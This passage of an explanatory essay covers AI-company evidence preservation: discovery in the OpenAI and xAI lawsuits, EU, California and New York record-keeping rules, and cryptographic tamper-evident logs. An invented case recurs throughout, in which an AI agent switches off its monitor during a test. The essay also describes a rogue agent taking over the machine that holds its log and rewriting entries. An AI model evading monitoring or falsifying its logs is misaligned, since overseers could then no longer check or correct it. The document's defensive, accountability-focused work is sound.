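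Brockman was less certain in private. That autumn he wrote that taking the non-profit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He also worried that if they said they were committed to the non-profit and then converted it three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI responded that Musk's lawyers had taken the entries out of context. The journal is strong evidence of what Brockman was thinking, because he wrote it at the time and for himself. But he was arguing with himself from one entry to the next, so it is much weaker evidence that the founders had agreed on a plan to deceive anyone. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, after Musk had left the board. In 2025 it converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation in which the non-profit kept a minority stake.

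The evidence closest to the invented case concerns the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023. At the time, the directors said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Two years later, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified that he had given the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He had sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak, but a copy survived, and lawyers questioned him about it. Without the lawsuit, the public might never have learned that these directors received the accusation before they voted. An investigator would want to establish the same thing about the researcher's memo.

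The trial did not resolve Musk's allegation that OpenAI abandoned its nonprofit mission. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors stopped at the first question on their form. They decided in less than two hours that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

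OpenAI's side argued that Musk knew about the company's plans all along, and his emails from 2017 supported this. The court did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise. Historians can use the exhibits to form their own view, but lawyers on each side chose the exhibits to help win the case.

### Self-deleting messages at xAI

The Texas case began in August 2025, when Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over the integration of ChatGPT into the iPhone. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of destroying evidence by using self-deleting messages. The accusation comes from an opposing party in the lawsuit, and its main witness, xAI's former finance chief, now works for OpenAI.

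His sworn account is specific, however. He worked at xAI from April to July 2025 and left just before it sued. When he arrived, an investor close to Musk told him to use disappearing messages, which he says were the company's default way of communicating. He discussed business with Musk only on Signal and XChat, X's messaging service, and Musk set those messages to delete within a week. They covered strategy, finances and how xAI's chatbot, Grok, compared with its competitors. Executives used shorter timers for more sensitive information. He did not recall anyone telling him to preserve documents, although xAI and Musk were already suing OpenAI in another case.

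Even if the account is true, a court would have to decide when xAI's duty to preserve these messages began. OpenAI suggests 10 June 2024, when Apple announced the integration and Musk threatened to ban Apple's devices from his companies. That seems early, because Musk was threatening to ban a product, not to sue. But a plaintiff must expect its own lawsuit for some time before filing it, and the witness was at xAI until a month before the filing. OpenAI also argues that the earlier litigation created a separate duty to preserve.

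Intent is harder to prove. The witness says Musk preferred short timers "to ensure that communications were not preserved", but executives may want that because they fear leaks or hackers rather than courts. Sutskever said he used disappearing email because he feared leaks. Shorter timers for more sensitive messages fit either motive.

OpenAI's motion also cites judges' earlier criticism of Musk, which deserves more weight than OpenAI's own accusations. In 2022, a Delaware court handling Twitter's lawsuit against him concluded that the people whose messages were at issue had probably let Signal automatically delete relevant messages. That makes the Texas allegation more plausible but does not prove it.

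xAI's answers addressed only part of the accusation. OpenAI had asked it to admit that its staff, including Musk, had used such tools to discuss matters relevant to the case. By OpenAI's account, xAI first refused to answer on grounds of relevance, then denied the claim because it was not currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI replied that nobody would be aware of messages that had deleted themselves. In a later dispute, described in MLex's *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026), X argued that Musk was not a plaintiff and that nobody was refusing to cooperate. It said OpenAI should ask Tesla and SpaceX for their emails directly.

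By late May, the plaintiffs had produced ten emails that Musk wrote, two of his text exchanges and none of his Signal or XChat messages, according to OpenAI's filing as summarised in MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026). Their lawyers had told Ray they were still working on the texts and XChat messages, and he gave them until 3 June to finish. Judge Mark Pittman then upheld Ray's order on the Tesla and SpaceX emails, 9to5Mac reported.

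Neither judge appears to have ruled on whether xAI destroyed evidence. OpenAI had asked for an order to stop the use of disappearing messages and for a neutral expert to investigate what was lost. An expert could check phone settings and interview employees, but could probably recover few of the messages, because Signal does not keep their content on its servers after delivery.

### Deleted books and preserved chats

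Newspapers and authors are suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement. They complain that it deleted evidence of how it trained its models. ChatGPT users have objected that the lawsuit made OpenAI keep too much data.

The deleted evidence includes Books1 and Books2, two collections of text that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The authors suing OpenAI say the books came from Library Genesis, a pirate library. OpenAI deleted both datasets in 2022, before it released ChatGPT and before the lawsuits began. It originally said it deleted them because it no longer used them. When the authors asked for internal discussions of the decision, OpenAI said the reasons were covered by legal privilege and tried to withdraw its earlier explanation.

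OpenAI's reasons for deleting the books matter because US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. If staff deleted them because they feared a lawsuit, that would suggest they knew they might be breaking the law. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang examined the employees' chat messages about the deletion and found most were not privileged because nobody in them was asking for legal advice. In November 2025 she also ordered OpenAI to hand over communications with its in-house lawyers about why it deleted the books. She held that OpenAI could not give an innocent reason and then use privilege to stop anyone from checking it. OpenAI said it would appeal.

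Her reasoning would limit what the invented company could hide by copying a lawyer into the executives' chat thread. But if the executives had really asked for legal advice about the researcher's memo, that part of the thread could stay secret permanently.

In May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days. Those users had no part in the lawsuit, and some had presumably discussed their health or marriages. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments. The court refused requests from individual users to join the case. OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended that September.

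By then, the two sides were arguing about who could read the conversations. The newspapers wanted a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected this offer, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and a court order restricts how the plaintiffs can use the logs. These measures reduce the privacy risk to users but don't eliminate it, because people often reveal who they are through what they write about themselves.

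Wang's decision kept OpenAI from choosing which conversations its opponents saw. However, the sample excludes business and education customers, as well as companies that use the models through OpenAI's developer interface, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It therefore provides little evidence of how other organisations used the models to make decisions.

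In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. They could therefore show how ChatGPT behaved without the filter. Wang also granted the plaintiffs access to parts of Brockman's journal and postponed a decision on whether to penalise OpenAI.

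*OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the 88 million conversations as "recently discovered". By then, the plaintiffs had been suing for more than two years. OpenAI may not have known what it had, which is common in large organisations, but the plaintiffs had no independent index they could have used to work out what to ask for.

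### What a plaintiff does not ask for

Discovery is limited to evidence relevant to the plaintiff's claims, which may not be what interests the public. In Texas, Musk's companies asked for the files of Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning advanced AI and resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products. 9to5Mac reported that the court refused, partly because Leike had not worked on the Apple integration. The court also denied the companies access to OpenAI's source code, according to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*. Ray made Apple hand over its policies on employees' use of chatbots, but not documents explaining why it had adopted them.

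All these refusals were reasonable in a case about competition between chatbots. But they mean that Leike's files, which could be among the best evidence of how OpenAI handled safety disputes, will stay private unless someone brings a different kind of case. In the invented example, people the model had injured would ask for the researcher's memo, but a competitor suing over the company's contracts probably wouldn't, and might not be allowed to see it even if it asked.

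Lawsuits are also slow. Brockman wrote the most-quoted journal entries in 2017, but the public didn't read them until 2026. Most of what companies hand over in discovery stays confidential, and outsiders generally see only what lawyers file in court or use at trial.

A settlement can end the process before that happens. In September 2026, Musk's companies dropped their claims against Apple but continued the case against OpenAI. *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a voluntary dismissal is not a finding about who was right. OpenAI asked to see the settlement agreement. Law360 reported that Pittman had it sent to him privately, and its article *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* says the court found it was not relevant to the remaining claims. If OpenAI settles too, the public may never see most of the documents the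 companies exchanged.

Some settlements require companies to destroy evidence. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and to destroy the downloaded files unless it had a legal duty to keep them. The authors had good reason to want this, but future historians will have less evidence of what Anthropic collected.

### What the EU, California and New York require

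Legislators can require companies to make and keep records before anyone sues. The EU's AI Act does this most directly, though its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or policing. Three of its articles concern records:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
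- **Article 18** requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, and the documentation of its quality controls, for ten years after the system goes on the market.
- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them and no other law sets a different period.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short enough that a company can often delete a log before an injured person finds a lawyer.

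Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025. For models released before that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must document how they trained and tested each model and give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office if it asks. For the most powerful models, the documentation must include evaluation results, and developers must record and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. The public has no general right to read the documentation.

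California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly regulates what AI developers publish. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and security details from these documents, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using models internally.

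Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this significantly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. In the invented case, the agent switched off its monitor during that kind of test, so the company would not have to report it. The exception makes sense, because a duty to report every bad test result would discourage companies from running demanding tests. But the state would have to rely on the company's own summary to learn about the result.

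New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It now closely resembles California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates a state office to receive the reports. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep enough detail about their safety tests for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards. That requirement appears to have been dropped during negotiations before the governor signed the law. None of these laws requires developers to keep retired models, and even with detailed records, nobody could fully repeat a test without the model.

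### The eight documents under these laws

Suppose that the invented company is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, is large enough for SB 53 to apply, and sells its model in the EU. Before anyone threatens to sue, its duties are roughly these:

| Document | Duty to keep or disclose it |
|---|---|
| Safety team's test report | The EU requires documentation of the results; California requires a published summary |
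| Researcher's dissenting memo | None |
| Transcript of the board meeting | None |
| AI summary of the meeting | None |
| Board minutes | Delaware requires a record of directors' meetings |
| Executives' chat thread | None |
| Notice of the release | Public records law covers the government's copy |
| AI agent's log of the test | None; the EU's logging rules do not cover tests before release |

No specific duty covers the documents that could best show whether the directors understood the researcher's objection. The company could satisfy the EU with accurate test results that do not mention any disagreement about what they meant. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A summary giving only the view of the head of the safety team might well qualify for that exemption. Delaware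 law requires minutes but specifies little about how detailed they must be.

The researcher could create better evidence by filing an internal report under SB 53. The law requires large developers to let employees who work on these risks report serious dangers anonymously, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company would then have difficulty claiming that its directors had never been told. But the board could vote before the next quarterly report, and the law sets no period for keeping the reports.

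Delaware law might also help if the memo was among the papers for the board meeting. Shareholders with a proper purpose can inspect minutes and the materials directors received for a decision. They would have to act before the company discarded the papers, and they might have to keep what they learned confidential.

Once the company expects a lawsuit over the model, the general duty to preserve evidence covers any of the eight documents that are relevant to the claims. Deleting documents to obstruct a federal investigation can also be a crime, even if the investigation has not yet begun, but prosecutors would have to prove that intent. Neither rule would have preserved a chat thread that was automatically deleted a week after the vote, months before the model harmed anyone.

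Legislators could close most of this gap by requiring developers to keep, for a fixed number of years, everything that directors and senior executives wrote or received about a major release. Companies would not have to publish any of it. The main drawback would be legal risk, since future plaintiffs could request the files, and some executives would respond by talking on the phone instead. Investigators would still be better off than they are now, because the memo, the transcript and the agent's log would survive, and people would have to explain under oath why there were no messages.

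## What cryptography can prove about a record

A law could make the invented company keep all eight documents, but someone could still rewrite the minutes the week after an accident. Cryptography can make such a change detectable, even if the person who made it controls the company's computers.

### From one hash to a Merkle tree

A hash function computes a short string from a file of any length. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, always produces 32 bytes. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, require that such a function be easy to compute and that nobody be able to find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same output. If someone changes the researcher's memo to say that the agent switched off its monitor in 4 runs instead of 14, the file's hash will be completely different, and anyone with a trustworthy copy of the original hash can detect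 the change.

A hash chain protects a whole series of documents and their order. The company starts with a string of zeros, joins it to the hash of the first document and hashes the result. It joins that result to the hash of the second document, hashes again, and so on. If H is the hash function and h1 to h8 are the hashes of the eight documents, each link is:

c(j) = H(c(j−1), h(j))

The last link, c(8), depends on every document. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that anyone who makes two different series end in the same value must have found a collision. For two series of equal length, the proof works backwards from the end. The final step gives the same output for both series, so its inputs were either identical or a collision. If they were identical, the last documents match and so do the links before them, and the same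 reasoning applies one step earlier. Because the series differ somewhere, this must eventually reach a collision.

Chains are slow for checking a single document. To check the memo against c(8), an investigator needs the link before it and the hashes of all six documents after it. In a chain of a million records, that could mean nearly a million hashes. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the documents in pairs, then hashing the pairs in pairs, until one value remains:

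```
                      root
               /                \
          h1234                  h5678
         /     \                /     \
      h12       h34          h56       h78
      / \       / \          / \       / \
    h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The memo is document 2. To prove that the tree includes it, the company gives the investigator the memo and three hashes: h1, h34 and h5678. The investigator then:

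1. hashes the memo to get h2
2. hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12
3. hashes h12 and h34 together to get h1234
4. hashes h1234 and h5678 together, and compares the result with the root the company published earlier

If the two roots match, the memo was in the tree when the company computed the root, and nobody has changed it since. The investigator does not need to read any of the other documents. Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of documents the tree can hold, so 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes, are enough for 2^20, or 1,048,576, documents.

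*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) adds one byte to the front of each document and a different byte to the front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. Without these bytes, someone could join h1 and h2 and pass off the resulting 64 bytes as a document, because they would hash to h12.

### Proving when a document existed

A root is useful only if someone outside the company recorded it before anyone had a reason to change the documents. Haber and Stornetta first considered having a time-stamping service keep a copy of each document, but the service could read the document, lose it, or lie about the date. Sending only the hash keeps the document private. The service adds the time and returns both with a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The service doesn't need to store anything. Many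 time-stamping services still work roughly this way.

That leaves the risk that the service will help a client to cheat. Haber and Stornetta proposed two defences. In the first, each time-stamp includes information from the requests just before it, and the client learns who made the next request. To back-date a document, the service would have to fit it into time-stamps that other clients already hold. In the second, the document's hash determines a random choice of *k* other clients, who must all sign the time. If a fraction *e* of clients is dishonest, a forger has to try about (1/*e*)^*k* versions of the document before the selection contains only accomplices. If 10 percent of clients are dishonest and 20 must sign, that is 10^20 attempts. If 90 percent are dishonest, about 440 signers would make forgery equally hard.

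Linking time-stamps does not rule out forgery. Haber and Stornetta accepted that a service could prepare a false chain long enough to exhaust anyone checking it, and Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* describes a collusion attack on the scheme. Wide publication makes forgery much harder. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) combined many requests in a tree, so that a single published value could cover them all. Haber and Stornetta's company later printed such a value every week in the *New York Times*, so changing an old entry would mean replacing newspapers in libraries around the world.

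A time-stamp shows that a document existed by a certain date, but the document could be much older. To prove that it is newer than some date, the writer has to include something nobody could have predicted before then, much as kidnappers photograph a hostage holding that day's newspaper. If the researcher's memo quoted a root published on Monday and received a time-stamp on Wednesday, it must have been finished between those days.

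Companies get the most from time-stamps if they stamp everything routinely. Haber and Stornetta observed that a business rarely knows which of its documents will turn out to be incriminating. By the time it finds out, it is too late to alter the ones it has already stamped. They suggested hashing each day's documents into a list and stamping the list, which would also reveal later whether anyone had destroyed a document. Stamping the executives' chat thread the night before the meeting would produce far more convincing evidence than stamping it the week after the accident.

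### When someone steals the log-keeper's key

An AI agent's log grows continually, often on a machine that the agent might take over. If the logging software protects every entry with the same secret key, an intruder who steals the key can rewrite the entire log.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, showed that changing the key after every entry can protect earlier log entries from forgery. The software uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the entry, derives the next key with a one-way function, and erases the old one. An intruder who steals key 500 can work out key 501 but not key 499, and so cannot forge the earlier entries. A trusted party elsewhere keeps the starting key and can recompute the others to check the log.

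*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) points out that checking a log this way is slow, because the trusted party has to recompute every key up to the entry in question. A more serious problem for accountability is that whoever holds the starting key can forge the whole log. If the company holds it, the method protects the log from a rogue agent but not from the company.

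An intruder can also delete the most recent entries, which leaves a shorter log that still looks valid. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes a system that prevents this by keeping an encrypted tag that always reflects the latest contents. An outsider who already has a root for the longer log would also notice the deletion.

Neither method can stop an intruder from writing false entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which describes a system for logging what AI agents do, says the system can protect only what it recorded before an intruder took control of the machine. Publishing roots more often shortens the stretch of log that an intruder can still rewrite.

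### Public logs and outside witnesses

The operator of a transparency log regularly signs and publishes the root of a Merkle tree, along with the number of entries. Anyone can ask for an inclusion proof, like the three hashes for the memo, or a consistency proof, which shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier root.

Suppose the log contained the company's first six documents when the operator published one root, and all eight when it published the next. The old root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The operator now supplies h1234, h56 and h78. An outsider hashes h1234 with h56 and gets the old root. The outsider then hashes h56 with h78, hashes h1234 with the result, and gets the new root. Both calculations used the same h1234 and h56, so the first six entries have not changed. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

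However, the operator could keep two trees, showing the regulator one without the researcher's memo and the researcher one that includes it. Each tree grows correctly, so both people's checks succeed, and they would discover the deception only if they compared roots. Laurie and colleagues warn that because of these "split views", users have to treat a log as a trusted third party unless some other mechanism protects them.

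Witnesses provide that protection. A witness is a server, run by someone other than the log's operator, that stores the last root it signed. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness signs a new root only after checking a consistency proof from the old one. People who rely on the log reject any root that too few witnesses have signed.

Requiring more witnesses to sign makes it harder to get two conflicting histories signed. If three of five witnesses must sign, two conflicting histories need six signatures, so a single dishonest witness that signs both could be enough. If four must sign, the two histories need eight signatures, and at least three witnesses have to cheat. But the log then can't publish a valid root when two witnesses are offline.

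Witnesses also have to be independent of each other. The first standard policy of Sigsum, a transparency log project, relied on three witnesses run by three companies, but Rudberg (2026) acknowledges in *Named policies for Sigsum* that all three companies have the same parent. transparency.dev reports that custodians have installed 15 dedicated witness devices, but one Google team backs the whole network. *Fortress* (2026) proposes that users' contacts detect conflicting histories instead, which would remove the need for a central bulletin board. Witnesses never examine what the entries contain, so they would sign the root of a log full of false minutes.

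### What Certificate Transparency caught and missed

These methods have had their longest large-scale test on the web. A browser accepts a site as a bank's real website because a certificate authority has signed a certificate for it. There are hundreds of these authorities, and in 2011 intruders used the keys of a Dutch one, DigiNotar, to issue hundreds of false certificates. The attack prompted Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which website owners can look for certificates they never requested.

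Certificate Transparency logs have exposed misconduct. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) cites the case of Symantec, a large certificate authority whose unauthorised certificates turned up in the logs. According to transparency.dev, the logs also helped Facebook find a violation of its internal policy in 2016.

But people have to read the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025 a Croatian authority, Fina, issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that the company Cloudflare uses for a service with millions of users. Fina said they were internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of abuse. The certificates were in public logs, yet Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders reported them. Cloudflare runs both a log and an alert service for its customers, but it admits in *Addressing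 the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that its alerts did not cover this kind of certificate. It had also left alerts off for some of its own domains because they produced too much noise. Even the discovery was lucky, because most software that might have used these certificates doesn't require them to be in a log.

The system's design also has a weakness. Website owners want certificates within seconds, so a log's operator immediately issues a signed promise to add the certificate to the log, usually within 24 hours. Browsers check for the promise but not the entry, partly because asking about an entry would tell the operator which site a user was visiting. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) argues that users are therefore mostly trusting the operators, and that the Merkle trees are close to unnecessary overhead. The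 original designers expected browsers to compare roots with each other, but according to the essay, no browser is known to have done so.

The formal analysis by Treitz and Künnemann partly supports this criticism. They find that the basic system can identify the guilty party only if the log is honest. The log must still be honest even if people compare roots, because a certificate missing from everyone's copy causes no disagreement. Checking operators' promises against their logs removes this requirement. Chrome does this for a sample of certificates, though Google runs the checks.

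Log operators have often failed, too. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log. In six cases the operator never added a certificate it had promised to add, and in four it published inconsistent roots. Izenpe, a Spanish operator, accidentally created a split view in 2016 by using the same key for a test log. Cosmic rays caused two failures. Ayer attributes none of the 23 to deliberate cheating by an operator, but he could not establish the cause of four, and a successful split view might never be discovered.

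AI records could avoid some of these problems because board minutes don't need to be logged within seconds. A company could wait for an inclusion proof instead of accepting a promise of later inclusion, as Ayer in effect recommends. Making companies take part would be harder. Certificate authorities use the logs because major browsers reject certificates without log receipts, and no one is yet in a position to reject an AI company's unlogged minutes. A regulator could create a similar pressure by refusing to accept a release notice unless the company had logged the board papers behind it.

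### Sealing a document for thirty years

Some records have to stay secret for decades. A company can use a cryptographic commitment to fix the content of a document now and reveal it later. In the simplest version, it publishes the document's hash in 2026 and the document itself in 2056, and anyone can check that they match.

A plain hash may reveal a short or predictable document. Suppose the company commits to a form showing how each of its nine directors voted. There are only 512 combinations of yes and no, so a journalist who knew the layout of the form could hash them all and find the match in less than a second. The company should generate a long random value *r* and publish H(*r*, document). If *r* is 32 bytes long, there are 2^256 possibilities for each combination of votes, far too many to try. Merkle trees need the same precaution, because the proof for the memo reveals h1, the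 hash of the test report. Each document needs its own random value, and someone has to keep that value safe for as long as the document.

A dishonest company could commit to two versions of the minutes, one in which the directors discussed the memo and one in which they didn't, and later reveal whichever it preferred. A log can prevent this if its rules allow only one set of minutes per meeting and require any correction to appear as a separate entry.

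The document also has to survive, and somebody must be able to read it in 2056. The company can deposit an encrypted copy, but a single custodian who held the key could lose it, use it early or give in to pressure to destroy it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several custodians. Suppose the key is the number 7. The company picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*. It gives three custodians the values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of them can redraw the line and find the key at *x* = 0. One custodian alone learns nothing about the key, because a line can be drawn from any possible key through that custodian's point. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes this strictly true.) A parabola instead of a line would require three custodians to cooperate, and more complicated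 curves would require more.

If any three of five custodians can rebuild the key, the key survives the loss of two shares, and two dishonest custodians cannot open the file. If each custodian has an independent 20 percent chance of losing its share over 30 years, the probability that at least three shares survive is about 94 percent. If the company required all five shares, the probability that the key could still be rebuilt would be only 33 percent.

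Key splitting cannot enforce the opening date, since any three custodians who agree can open the file early. The company might also deposit an encrypted blank page. An auditor can discourage this by opening a few randomly chosen deposits as they arrive.

### Renewing hashes and signatures

In 1991 Haber and Stornetta mentioned Ronald Rivest's MD4 as a practical hash function that seemed reasonably secure. Researchers had found collisions in MD4 by 1996, and they found them in two of its successors, MD5 and SHA-1, in 2004 and 2017. When a hash function fails, every old time-stamp that relied on it comes into doubt, whereas a bank's past payments stay valid even if its hash function later fails.

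Haber and Stornetta proposed renewing time-stamps. While the old hash function is still secure, the custodian hashes the document and its old time-stamp together with a newer function, and has the result time-stamped. This preserves the original date, because nobody could have forged the old time-stamp when the new one was made. The custodian needs the document or its encrypted file, because rehashing only the old hash would preserve the old function's weakness. Over thirty years, someone also has to remember to renew the time-stamps before each function is broken, and have the money to do it.

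| Method | Standing in late 2026 | Use for a 30-year record |
|---|---|---|
| MD5 and SHA-1 hashes | Broken; researchers have produced collisions | None |
| SHA-256 hashes | No practical collision appears to be public | Good, with renewal |
| RSA and elliptic-curve signatures | Still common, but a large quantum computer could forge them | Only with early renewal |
| ML-DSA signatures | US standard since 2024, designed to resist quantum computers | Good, preferably alongside another scheme |
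| SLH-DSA signatures | US standard since 2024, with security that depends on hashes | Good, though the signatures are large |
| Shamir's key splitting | Does not depend on any problem being hard to compute | Good |

Quantum computers threaten signatures much more than hashes. The best known quantum search would need around 2^128 steps to find an input that matches a given SHA-256 hash, which is far beyond any foreseeable machine. The web is moving towards heavier use of hashes, partly because quantum-resistant signatures are large. Google's Chrome team announced in *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) that it would develop certificates based on Merkle trees, which let one signature cover a very large number of certificates. *A Hands-On Implementation of Merkle Tree Certificates for the Post-Quantum Web* (Trzupek, 2026) gives the third quarter of 2027 as Google's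 target for a quantum-resistant list of trusted authorities. Some witness operators have also started to prepare. For example, IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page lists a quantum-resistant ML-DSA key next to a conventional one for its witnesses. If users require both signatures, a forger has to break both schemes.

AI makes the lifetime of these schemes harder to predict. Kao's theorems show that tampering with a chain is at least as hard as finding a collision, but nobody has proved that finding collisions is hard. The evidence that it is hard is decades of failed attempts by skilled people. AI systems are now finding new results in cryptography, so the next decade will bring far more attempts than the last. None of these results appears to have broken SHA-256, and systems designed in 2026, such as *Agent Flight Recorder*, still rely on it. Even so, an archive should renew its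 time-stamps without waiting for a published attack. It could reduce the risk by stamping each document under two unrelated hash functions from the start.

Secrecy cannot be renewed in this way. If someone copies an encrypted file today and the encryption fails in 2040, they can read it then, even if the custodian has since re-encrypted its own copy. Highly sensitive documents therefore need physical protection as well, and custodians should avoid distributing even encrypted copies too widely.

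### False, lost and missing documents

A time-stamp on a board secretary's claim that the directors "considered all safety concerns" would show that nobody had altered the claim since it was stamped, but not that it was true.

A hash also cannot recover a lost document. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that publishing a commitment does not keep the underlying evidence available, which requires a separate arrangement. If the company destroyed the memo, the hash would show only that some document had existed. The hash could still help a court, because the company would have to explain why it couldn't produce a document it had logged. It would help much more if the researcher had kept a copy of the memo, along with the random value and the inclusion proof. The researcher could then prove that the company had logged this same document before the vote.

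Omissions are the hardest problem. If the executives settle the release by telephone, the logs will show no gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly does not aim for completeness. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) explains that if nobody wrote an entry, a verifier has nothing to check. Its system does not approve an AI agent's action until it has safely stored a record of the decision, but this works only for actions that need the system's approval. Du and Chen (2026) present *Audita*, a system for deciding which robots or AI agents caused an accident, and concede that anyone who examines only the records cannot see influence outside the recorded channel.

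Outsiders can look for omissions by comparing the log with an independent list of meetings, which they might compile from building access records, directors' travel claims and the video-call provider's invoices. An auditor picks meetings from the list at random and asks for the record of each one, with proof that it was in the log before the selection. The company then can't fill gaps by writing the missing minutes after the auditor asks for them.

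The sample can be small. If 5 percent of meetings have no record, each check has a 95 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. The probability that 60 checks all find nothing wrong is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent, so the auditor will find at least one missing record about 95 percent of the time. If only 1 percent of meetings lack a record, the auditor needs about 300 checks for the same confidence.

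Random checks can detect a habit of leaving meetings unrecorded, but they are likely to miss a single crucial omission. If the board failed to record one meeting out of 1,000, an auditor who checked 60 at random would have a 6 percent chance of finding it. Auditors should therefore check every meeting close to a major release and sample the rest, though they will still miss any meeting that isn't on the list.

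### The right to erasure

European data protection law lets people ask an organisation to delete their personal data. The law has exceptions, including for legal claims and archiving in the public interest, but they will not cover every name in an AI agent's log. A transparency log cannot drop an entry without changing its root, which would make later consistency proofs fail.

The usual solution is to put only the hash in the log and store the document elsewhere, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do. To erase a document, the custodian destroys every copy of both the document and the random value that went into its hash. The hash stays in the log, but nobody can use it to test a guess about what the document said. Whether this satisfies the law can depend on the circumstances, because European regulators do not accept that hashing personal data automatically makes it anonymous.

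A company could use the same procedure to destroy the researcher's memo and claim to be protecting the privacy of the people it names, much as the East German government did with the Stasi's files in 1989. Two rules would make this harder. Every erasure should create a new log entry that states who ordered it and on what legal ground, without repeating the personal data. The company should also hash each paragraph of a document separately, with its own random value, so that the custodian can delete one paragraph and leave the others. An investigator could then read the memo without the paragraph about a customer and still prove that the rest of the text was in the original.

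## Tests of logging systems, and proof that a model has been kept

Cryptography can protect an AI agent's log only after software has written it. In 2026 several engineers built and tested such software. They looked mainly for entries that were changed after being stored and entries that never reached the log.

### Changed entries

AuditWeave is a small software library that logs each step of AI-assisted work, including the source documents, the model's output, the conclusion and any human approval. Each entry points to the earlier entries it relied on, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to its evidence. The entries form a hash chain. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, assumes that the original log is truthful and that someone later tampers with the stored file. He edited, reordered, deleted and inserted entries, 500 times each, and the checking program detected all 2,000 changes. Recording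 an event took about 22 microseconds, compared with 0.24 microseconds without the protection. The added time hardly matters, because a call to an AI model usually takes at least tens of milliseconds.

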